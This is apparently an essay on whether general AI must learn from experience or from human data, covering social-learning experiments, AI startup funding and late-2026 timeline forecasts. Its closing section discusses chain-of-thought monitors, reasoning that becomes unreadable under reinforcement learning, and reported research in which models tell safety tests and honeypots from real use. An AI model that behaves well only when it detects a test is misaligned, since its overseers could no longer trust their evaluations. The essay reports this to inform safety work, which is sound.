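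At that point copying and exploring yield the same average return, 6, so the mix of copiers and explorers stops changing. The average would also be 6 if nobody had ever copied. If everyone copied, nobody would notice that the fish had moved, and the average would eventually fall to zero.

People can escape the paradox by checking what they copy. Suppose everyone first tries the place they copied and explores only if they catch nothing. Then 80% of people earn 10 points, and the other 20% lose 4 points by exploring and end up with 6, for an average of 9.2. If the check took a point from everyone, the average would still be 8.2. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that later models have found a range of conditions in which copying benefits a whole population, and that people in laboratory experiments copy less than they should.

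*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) reports a computer tournament that tested many more strategies, with 104 entries competing for a first prize of €10,000. Simulated agents chose among 100 behaviours whose payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour and learn its exact payoff, watch other agents and get less reliable information, or use a behaviour it already knew. Agents received payoffs only when they used a known behaviour. They lived for 50 rounds on average, and those with higher payoffs had more offspring.

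The best strategies learned almost entirely by watching others, although trying something new took no longer and gave exact information. The winner, discountmachine, also took into account how old its information was. Successful strategies spent little time learning and did so mostly when payoffs fell, a sign that the environment had changed.

Copying worked in the tournament because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw options that others had already tested and kept. Discovery was still necessary, and it could come from rival strategies trying new behaviours or from an agent copying wrongly and stumbling on one that nobody was using.

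Copying also helps when a nearly correct attempt gets no reward. In *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016) had people design virtual arrowheads for simulated hunts, by trial and error or by copying others. In some versions, designs close to the best gave no useful feedback, so copying was valuable because people couldn't improve gradually towards a good design. AlphaStar faced a similar difficulty in StarCraft, and so does a language model when all its attempts at a problem fail.

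#### Learning when to copy

People may learn through reinforcement when to copy others. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, participants repeatedly chose between two coloured squares while seeing what others had chosen. For one group the majority usually picked the better square, and for the other group the minority did. Everyone then chose between two new squares with equal rewards. On the first choice, 92% of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30% of the second.

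Schultner and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person gives a weight to each feature of a choice, such as its colour or popularity, and adjusts the weights after each reward. This supports part of Sutton's view, because people could decide whom to copy by the same process they use to learn everything else. It also supports Patel's view, because people can learn a great deal by copying even if copying isn't a basic learning process.

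### Better wheels without better theories

Henrich's argument implies that a group can improve a tool that none of its members fully understands. In 2019 Derex and colleagues tested this with students in Lille, who worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by sliding weights along its four spokes, then passed on the last two settings and their speeds to the next person.

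Across 14 chains, the wheels' average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. The students' understanding apparently didn't improve. When asked which of two wheels would be faster, for ten pairs of wheels, the first people in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the last got 4.5.

In a second version, students also passed on a written theory. The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and where its centre of mass lies, but only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both. Those who inherited half of the explanation mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and they understood the other half worse than students who inherited no theory. This is a small, measurable example of Silver and Sutton's worry about inherited error, and it occurred even though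 the students could run their own experiments.

A repeat of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg weakens the claim about understanding. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, again found that the wheels got faster. But the written theories also improved over the first four people in each chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the quiz about pairs of wheels had no clear relation to speed, so the quiz may have missed what people learned. Another version, in Lyon, found that people could improve their understanding of the wheel just by working with it, without inheriting anything.

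These experiments give good evidence that a tool can improve faster than anyone's explanation of it, but they don't show that understanding plays no part. They also don't show what copying can do alone, because every student had five attempts and saw the speed of each, which is a grounded reward. If the students had only reproduced the settings they received, the last wheel would have been no faster than the first. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, says that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for a group to make this kind of progress.

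### What carries over to machines

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors describe language models as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries. On this view, a model passes on what people have found out but doesn't make discoveries of its own, because it doesn't test ideas against the world as a child does.

This fits a base model fairly well. It fits less well once developers train a model on results, since a system that writes a new proof and has a program check it does more than pass on what people know. The wheel experiments also blur the line between transmission and discovery, because a student who copied a setting, changed it slightly and kept the faster version was doing both. A library can't do this because it can't test the advice in its books.

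Human copying is also more selective than next-token training. Agents in the tournament usually used the behaviour that worked best for them, because those that earned more had more offspring. Someone who posts bad medical advice online, by contrast, may lose nothing. Children consider whether an action looked deliberate, and adults learn from rewards when to follow a crowd. A model in pretraining can learn to tell good sources from bad ones, but its loss doesn't reward it for preferring the good ones.

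Rogers's paradox applies quite directly to models. A model whose training has ended is like a copier who can't tell that the fish have moved. As models write more of the web, later models will increasingly copy other copiers, and their information may be older than it looks. In the fishing example, the remedy was to copy an answer, test it, and explore when it fails. This is the best support from human learning for training on human data first and using reinforcement learning second. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* similarly argues that trial and error works best when guided by a structure such as an apprenticeship.

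But the human case supports Sutton about what comes before imitation. A child acts and predicts for months before she imitates much, and she keeps learning from experience while she copies others. A pretrained model starts by imitating. Human learning therefore gives little reason to think that imitation is a good foundation for a system that has never acted.

People also copy for reasons that may not apply to machines. An agent in the tournament lived for about 50 rounds and faced 100 behaviours, so it could not try them all. A young hunter has even less time, and a mistake can kill him. AlphaGo Zero had no such limits and learned Go without human games. Copying is still useful to a machine when trials are slow or dangerous, or when it has to share people's conventions, as in Diplomacy.

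Every general intelligence we know of learned partly from experience, which gives some support to the claim that such learning is necessary. But each of them also had a body and a childhood, and the same reasoning would make those necessary too. Patel pointed out to Sutton that AI systems can already solve difficult mathematics problems, which almost no animal can do, but lack the continual learning that all mammals have. Engineers have therefore already departed from the order evolution followed. No animal acquired language before it could learn from experience, so we have no biological example to show whether that ability can be added afterwards.

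## Where researchers and investors have placed their bets

Ten years ago, DeepMind and OpenAI put much of their effort into the kind of learning Sutton recommends. DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games from the screen and the score, and later to play Go and StarCraft. OpenAI built Gym, a standard set of games and simulated environments for training such agents, and used reinforcement learning to play Dota 2 and control a robotic hand.

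OpenAI also tried to get beyond games. Shunyu Yao, an early builder of agents based on language models, describes the attempt in the essay *The Second Half* (2025). Two OpenAI projects, World of Bits and Universe, tried to turn the computer and the internet into one large game. An agent that mastered it could have done most desk work. But OpenAI's agents never came close to using a computer or navigating the web, and learning one game did not make an agent better at the next.

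From about 2018 to 2020, effort moved to pretraining language models on text. Silver and Sutton write that this was attractive because human text contains examples of a huge variety of tasks, so one model could do many things passably, whereas a reinforcement learning agent did one thing superbly. As a result, they write, the field largely discarded learning from experience. Silver later played a central role in building Google's Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* (2026).

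Reinforcement learning survived as RLHF, but Silver and Sutton think this version left out much of what mattered. For example, human raters judged answers that an agent would otherwise have had to evaluate with its own value function. OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. With these models, developers were again spending heavily on learning by trial and error, this time starting from a language model.

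Silver and Sutton divide this history into eras of simulation, human data and experience. Their sketch of reinforcement learning's share of the effort in each era reflects how two leading participants remember the change, but it doesn't measure how many people or chips moved between approaches.

### Two explanations of the same history

Silver and Sutton think the early agents stalled because simulators, unlike the real world, pose closed problems with one exact reward. In their view, language models got past that difficulty by learning from human text, but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. AlphaZero had that ability, and found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. They expect the era of experience to combine the breadth of language models with the discoveries of the game-playing agents.

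Yao argues that the early agents lacked prior knowledge. He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the *priors*, or what the agent already knows when it starts. For decades researchers worked mostly on algorithms, paid less attention to environments and ignored priors, starting nearly every experiment from scratch. He now thinks these priorities were backwards, and that once the priors and the environment are right, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

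When Yao built CALM, an agent based on GPT-2 that played text adventure games, he found that pretraining alone wasn't enough. CALM needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and what it learned didn't transfer to new ones. People do much better on a first attempt, and he thinks this is because they can reason before acting. A player might think that the dungeon is dangerous, that she needs a weapon, and that a locked chest may contain one.

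In the classical theory, letting an agent think should make it perform much worse. Yao imagines two boxes, one of which contains a million dollars. Choosing at random is worth $500,000 on average. If someone adds 998 empty boxes, a random choice is worth only $1,000, and letting an agent think is like adding an endless supply of mostly empty boxes. But a player who has opened many boxes in other games might narrow the thousand down to four, making her choice worth $250,000. In Yao's account, pretraining gives a language model this kind of practice, so reasoning helps it, though it would overwhelm an agent starting from nothing.

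Yao's account explains the early agents' failure to transfer better than Silver and Sutton's does, since Universe was an attempt to escape closed simulators and it failed too. But Yao's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. GPT-2 was a weak model, so the later success of agents that reason could owe as much to larger models as to the reasoning. His history also can't rule out that a better algorithm would have worked without priors, because OpenAI stopped trying.

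Yao is also closer to Sutton than his remark about algorithms suggests. He complains that benchmarks treat tasks as independent, whereas a software engineer gets better at fixing a company's code as she becomes familiar with it. An agent that fixes hundreds of problems in the same code gains no such familiarity. Yao wants new tests that would expose this weakness, which Sutton wants to fix with new algorithms.

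### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to try again without the priors. The entrepreneur Geordie Rose registered it in Britain in November 2025 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving Google DeepMind.

In April, Muvija M of Reuters reported that Ineffable had raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major funding). The American venture firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia, Google and the British government took part. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), by the company's law firm, Cooley, confirms that the company was valued at $5.1 billion including the new money, so the investors bought a little over a fifth of it.

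Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from its own experience, from basic movement to scientific breakthroughs. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which announces Sequoia's investment, Huang and Lin describe a system with no pretraining or imitation that might rediscover language and derive the laws of physics. This is the purest form of the starting-point claim, and they call the bet "genuinely contrarian".

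Their evidence comes from Silver's earlier work at DeepMind. They write that training AlphaGo purely through self-play, without human games, raised its rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But most of that rise came from better network design.

Some of Ineffable's staff know how hard it can be to learn without human data. Kahn reports that in September 2026 the company took on six people it calls cofounders, and that three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. AlphaStar played StarCraft very badly when it trained without human games. Oh will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. The company may have better methods now, and it can choose simulated worlds that are easier to explore than StarCraft.

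Ineffable had no product, revenue or public roadmap when it announced the round, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* (2026). In June, Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026) reported that the company would use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google. By late 2026, an Nvidia executive was listing Ineffable with Amazon and Google Cloud among the companies already running those systems, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. The company has begun using its money, but these reports don't show what its agents have learned.

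### Other companies with a stake in the argument

Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with Khurram Javed, also aims to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. Sequoia Capital describes the lab's goal as a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and stays coherent. But the OaK design still lacks reliable continual learning.

The Tech reports that Yann LeCun has raised over a billion dollars, which gives his company, AMI Labs, about as much money as Ineffable. He and Silver both reject language models as a route to superintelligence, but LeCun's proposed replacement relies much less on reward. If either company succeeded with its chosen method, both language models and the other company's method would look less necessary.

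Some founders helped to build the systems they now want to replace or extend. Jerry Tworek, who played a key role in OpenAI's reasoning models, left to start Core Automation. According to The Decoder, he thinks that models will hit a ceiling as long as they can't learn directly from live data. This differs from Silver and Sutton's ceiling because he attributes it to the weights no longer changing after training. Even a model that had learned entirely from experience would hit it if its developers then froze the weights.

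Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is harder to classify. The Decoder says that he founded it to explore approaches beyond current language models, and counts him among researchers who doubt that the Transformer, the network design behind those models, can reach superintelligence alone. But a network's design is separate from the source of its data. R1 is a Transformer that learned partly from experience, and a new kind of network could still train on human text. Sutskever has also argued that a model trained to predict text can surpass the people who wrote it, so founding the company doesn't show that he has accepted the ceiling claim.

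Recursive Superintelligence, founded by Richard Socher, aims to build AI that improves itself. An early report on the site Creati.ai, *Google DeepMind Pioneer David Silver Leaves to Found Superintelligence Startup* (2026), calls the company Recursive AI and describes funding talks at a valuation of $4 billion. The company's goal fits either side of the dispute, because a system that redesigned itself might train on text, experience or both.

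Reflection AI has gone furthest towards the mainstream. Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in 2024. Antonoglou had co-authored AlphaGo Zero with Silver. In October 2026 the company released Beam, an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and modify) for programming and agent tasks. Reflection says Beam's scores on reasoning tests are comparable to those of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia discusses boosting Reflection investment, computing deal* (2026). The company concedes that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, is more capable, according to Finanzen.net's *NVIDIA-Aktie* (2026).

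Beam competes with ordinary language models at what they already do. Its scores can't show whether a system could manage without human data, or how much of Beam's ability came from reinforcement learning.

Nvidia holds an $800 million stake in Reflection. In October the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy the company, increase its stake, or hire Reflection's staff and license its technology. The talks were at an early stage, with no terms agreed. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, notes that hiring the staff might avoid a lengthy regulatory review.

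### How the sums compare

Ineffable's $1.1 billion first funding round is a record for Europe, but small by the standards of language model developers. Reflection, a small one, had discussed raising $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion, about five times Ineffable's. It has also signed computing deals worth billions of dollars with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have far larger budgets than Reflection.

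The leading laboratories now spend part of those budgets on reinforcement learning, so the budgets aren't simply a bet against Silver. Reinforcement learning probably took no more than a few percent of the computing used to train R1-Zero, but the share could be much higher in today's leading models. A large laboratory that spent a tenth of a $20 billion computing budget on reinforcement learning would spend $2 billion, nearly twice what Ineffable raised. Silver's company may therefore have less money for reinforcement learning than the companies he says are on the wrong path. Ineffable differs from them in starting without a language model.

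### What the investments say about who is right

A well-informed investor could buy into Ineffable at a $5.1 billion valuation while thinking Silver is probably wrong. Suppose the company would be worth $1 trillion if it built superintelligence and nothing if it didn't. Ignoring later funding rounds, which would shrink her share, she would break even on average if the chance of success were about 0.5%. An average return of ten times her money would require a chance of about 5%.

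The same calculation for Reflection, at $25 billion, gives a break-even chance of 2.5%. Investors may expect to make money from a good programming model whether or not it leads to superintelligence, so the higher figure doesn't mean they think Reflection's approach is five times as likely to produce it.

Several of Ineffable's backers have reasons to invest that don't depend on the theory. Nvidia sells the chips that the company uses and Google rents them out, so both earn money from the attempt even if it fails. Both also profit from language models. The British government says it wants to strengthen the country's AI industry, and the British Business Bank's $20 million is less than 2% of the round. Index Ventures, another investor, calls the deal "the ultimate people bet" in its announcement, *The Superlearner*. That is a judgement of Silver's record, which is excellent, but people who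 have done very well with one method may be slow to see its limits.

Researchers' choices of where to work are slightly better evidence, because a researcher usually has only one job at a time and knows the technical problems well. Tworek left a leading position at OpenAI to work on continual learning. But researchers who are content with language models mostly stay where they are and make no announcement, so a list of departures makes dissent look more common than it is.

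Ineffable's funding allows it to run an experiment that few others have a reason to run. If Yao is right, an agent trained from scratch in one simulated world will have to start almost from scratch in the next. Ineffable could train an agent across many simulated worlds, put it in one it had never seen, and compare it with a language model given the same amount of practice there. The new world would have to be unlike anything in human writing, or the language model would start with an unfair advantage.

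If the agent trained from scratch learned faster, that would be strong evidence that general ability doesn't have to come from human text. It wouldn't show that learning this way is necessary, since a language model might reach general ability another way. If the agent did worse, Silver could answer that the simulated worlds were too simple or the budget too small. The second answer would be hard to dismiss, because a billion dollars is little compared with what has been spent on language models.

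## What the dispute means for forecasts of timing and speed

People who disagree about human data also tend to disagree about when general AI will arrive and how fast it will improve afterwards. If learning from human data caps models at about expert level, language models might still reach that level soon, but progress would then slow until someone found a new method. If there is no such cap, current trends should carry models past human level at about the same pace. For people who favor training on human data first and adding reinforcement learning second, the pace depends on how much it costs developers to add more reinforcement learning. People who think language models are the wrong starting point expect general AI to arrive later, but some expect it to improve much faster once the right method exists.

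A ceiling at expert level might not hold progress back for long. Thousands of copies of a system as good as an excellent AI researcher could work day and night, and they might find the method that gets past the ceiling.

### What each gain from reinforcement learning costs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to drive much progress. He compared it with *inference*, the computing a model uses each time it answers, which developers can increase by letting the model write out longer reasoning. Using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models, he found that 100 times as much inference produced the same gain as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

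Suppose a company spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Making the reinforcement learning 100 times larger costs another $99 million, which is affordable. Making it 100 times larger again raises its cost to $10 billion. The company could get the same gain by letting the model think 100 times longer, which would raise the cost of an answer from, say, one cent to a dollar. The extra training would be cheaper only if the company sold more than about ten billion answers.

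In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint of the same work, Ord writes that developers could afford such large increases only because they started from a very low base. He expects most further gains from this kind of training to come from longer reasoning, which makes every answer more expensive. He concludes that general AI is further away than many people think. If the first system to match human experts were very expensive to run, its owner could run fewer copies, so progress after its arrival would also be slower.

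Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that longer reasoning is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that no amount of reasoning would have let them do before. The paper adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3.

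A larger study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, shows that the gains from such training level off. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) and fitted S-shaped curves to the results, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens. A curve for one model doesn't show where a better base model would level off, so the study can't settle whether a developer who improves both the base model and the reinforcement learning will run out of gains.

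Some of the recent speed-up may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time for task length fell from seven months to about three and a half. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this happened because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale, which can happen only once. If progress runs at double speed for nine months and then returns to its old pace, it stays nine months ahead of the old trend. The commenter expected the total gain to be less than a year.

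Progress has not slowed since then, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Ord. He had assumed that developers were no longer managing to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's loss figures fitted that assumption while they stayed flat up to late 2025, but they fell steeply in 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is an artefact, in which case his assumption may still hold.

The gains may also be concentrated in areas that reinforcement learning targets. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. If so, extrapolating from popular benchmarks would give too early a date for systems that can do everything people do.

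### Waiting for a missing ability or a new method

In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave a different reason to expect longer timelines, that models don't learn on the job. On this view, general AI won't arrive until models can learn continually, however well they do on exams. Solving that problem would also speed up later progress if copies of an agent could pool what they learned, as Sutton expects.

Patel has since changed his forecast. Mowshowitz lists him in *Quickly, There's No Time* among the people who moved towards shorter timelines in November 2026.

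In his 2025 *Foom & Doom* essays, Steven Byrnes expects general AI to arrive late, through a different, brain-like method that nobody has found yet. Once somebody finds the method, he expects AI built on it to go very quickly from unimpressive to far beyond human ability, with little computing. The human brain is the main reason to take this forecast seriously, because it runs on about 20 watts and learns from one lifetime of experience, not from trillions of words.

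On this view, companies could run the new method as soon as it worked, on the chips they are already buying for language models. If one copy needed ten chips, a company with a million chips could run 100,000 copies at once. Progress would not have to wait for new data centres, whereas under Ord's account it partly does.

The best precedent for such a jump is AlphaGo Zero, which went from random play to beating AlphaGo Lee in three days. But DeepMind had spent years on earlier Go programs, and a Go program can play as many games as its computers allow. In fields less well defined than Go, new methods usually start out weak and take years to become useful. No brain-like method of the kind Byrnes describes has appeared in public, so his forecast has not really been tested. Continued progress in language models counts against his view that the future method will reach general intelligence first,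 but it is weak evidence about how fast that method would improve.

### The forecasts of late 2026

The best-known short timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its milestones don't depend on how a system learned. An *Automated Coder* is an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is one that the company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Neither milestone requires treating patients or doing manual work, so a system could reach both and still lack much of what Sutton means by intelligence.

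The group's forecasts moved slowly for most of 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because they now thought METR's task lengths were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only slight changes.

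On 5 November, METR published its investigation of Anthropic, which found that progress there was about twice as fast as before. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the speed-up could come from using AI in research. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters expected one in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown.

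The forecast changed so much because faster research may lead to still faster research. If a Superhuman AI Researcher is three years away at the old pace, it could arrive sooner as research speeds up.

| How fast progress runs | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| The old pace throughout | 36 months |
| 1.7 times the old pace throughout | 21 months |
| 1.7 times at first, doubling every year | 14 months |
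| 1.7 times at first, doubling every six months | 11 months |

METR's measurement is evidence about the starting pace, but the last three rows differ in how that pace changes, which is much harder to measure. METR's estimate of the current pace is also uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to three times the old pace. Even if the pace never changes again, the low end gives 28 months and the high end gives 12.

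If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speed-up came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning late, there may be no feedback loop, and the second row is closer to the truth than the last row.

Few outsiders can check METR's evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. An outsider would need that analysis more than any other part of the report to choose between the rows of the table.

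Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, was more alarmed. He saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks.

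OpenAI's own measurements show fast progress but a large remaining role for people. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

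Ramez Naam found that AI's progress on real work lags behind the forecasts, and he thinks this is because forecasters rely too heavily on tasks that a program can mark. Reinforcement learning also has the best rewards on these tasks, so if he is right, the forecasts may be roughly correct for mathematics and programming but years too early for management or medicine.

#### Pachocki's avalanche

In a post OpenAI published in November 2026, Jakub Pachocki warned that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He thinks deep learning research could see a run of results as sudden as the recent one in mathematics, because people in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. He concedes that deep learning research relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

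He also expects new and unpredictable abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. The model that began settling open problems was at about 0.76. Closing that gap would take five or six months at the rate of improvement Cotra and Denain measured since February 2026, but around three years at the rate of the previous years. The date therefore depends mostly on whether the steep fall in 2026 was a new trend or the result of a backlog.

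Nobody can say what those abilities will be, so even a correct date for the window would not be a date for general AI. Pachocki adds that as models approach the lowest possible loss, their loss will fall more slowly, but each small improvement will bring a larger gain in ability. A flattening curve might therefore not mean that gains in ability are slowing.

These forecasts all assume that language models can do AI research well enough to improve their successors. Today's research agents train with reinforcement learning as well as prediction, so the forecasts don't require prediction alone to be enough. If the agents stop improving at expert level, the forecasts still allow a large speed-up from running many copies. The ceiling claim would weaken the forecasts much more if the ceiling lay below the best researchers' judgement about what to work on.

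### Experiments that take a month

Learning from experience can be very fast or very slow, depending on how long the results take. Silver and Sutton call this wait a "natural brake" and give the example of a new drug, whose real-world trials "cannot be completed overnight" even if AI designs it.

AlphaProof is an example of a system that can gain experience quickly. It generated about a hundred million proofs, and its main reinforcement learning used about 80,000 chip-days. If that training produced all of the proofs, each chip produced about 1,250 a day. By contrast, a single experiment can take a month if it involves growing a crop of cells and measuring how they respond to a compound.

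| | Proofs | Month-long experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Results a year from one chip or one laboratory bench | 456,000 | 12 |
| Results a year from 4,000 chips or benches | 1.8 billion | 48,000 |
| Time for all 4,000 to produce 100 million results | 20 days | about 2,100 years |

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because an experiment can give thousands of measurements, while a proof mostly shows that one chain of steps works. A good scientist also learns much more from each trial than AlphaProof did. But extra benches help only up to a point. If finding a better material takes 60 improvements of a month each, and researchers need the result of each to design the next, the search takes five years whether they have one bench or 4,000.

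An accurate simulator removes the wait for real-world results. Where no good simulator exists, old records help because the time it took to produce them has already passed. GraphCast, for example, learned from nearly 40 years of weather data without waiting for any of it. This gives a practical advantage to systems that begin with human and observational data. An agent that starts from nothing in the physical world has to spend that time again, so the brake Silver and Sutton describe applies most strongly to the purest form of their own proposal.

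Waiting for experiments also slows AI research, though less severely. Small experiments finish quickly, but gw notes that outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months. A company that ran them one after another could finish only three or four a year, even if AI wrote all the code.

Small experiments can also mislead, because some algorithms help much more at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. This matters for a *software-only intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. Some past gains from better algorithms came only because companies also had more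 computing each year, so with a fixed number of chips the gains would be smaller than in the past. Davidson thinks the effect is probably slight, because companies likely measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and computing doesn't grow much in that time. He asks them to publish the data that would test this.

So the need for trials would slow an AI system that improves drugs or crops much more than one that improves AI. Software could become far more capable while medicine changed slowly, at least until the better software could learn from fewer trials.

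### Readable reasoning and human habits

The route to general AI also affects how easily people can supervise it. A language model that reasons in words leaves a record that people, or programs called *chain-of-thought monitors*, can read for signs of deception. The written steps may not reflect everything the model computes, but supervisors can learn more from them than from a page of numbers.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's reasoning less legible. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and when DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. Competing developers might accept less readable reasoning to get better performance. Silver and Sutton expect agents to stop thinking in human language, which might leave no readable record at all.

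An agent that learns over long periods in the world would also give people fewer chances to step in, as Silver and Sutton admit. They see its ability to adapt as an advantage, since it could work around a broken machine or adjust to a pandemic where a fixed system might carry on as before. But because the agent keeps changing, a safety test done in January may be a poor guide to its behavior in June. Developers can test a model with frozen weights once and know that everyone is using the version they tested.

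Human data has a second benefit if Byrnes is right that models pick up ordinary decency from it. He expects an agent that learned only from reward to go from harmless to superhuman quickly, which would leave its developers little chance to find and correct mistakes in the reward. Slow physical trials would give the developers more time, but only while the agent depended on those trials.

The human-data route isn't safe by default either. Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing models for bad behaviour to get worse as loss falls, because models will become better at noticing when they are in a test. Girit, Hariharan and Shor found signs of this in research published by METR in November 2026. They used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often noticed that the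 surroundings looked fake, or that the task was a *honeypot*, a temptation set up to see whether they would misbehave. A model that behaves well when it recognises a honeypot may behave differently when it doesn't recognise one.

Pachocki doubts that safety research will move fast enough to allow pretraining to speed up as much as it could. He proposes that companies agree on limits, measured partly by log-perplexity, and not cross them until they reach a specific safety goal, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed shared measures in December and wrote that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But he pointed out that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

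That gap would be widest for the kind of system Silver wants to build. An agent never trained on text would have no meaningful log-perplexity, so it could become superhuman without approaching a limit of this kind. A shared limit would need to include tests of what a system can do, regardless of what it learned from.
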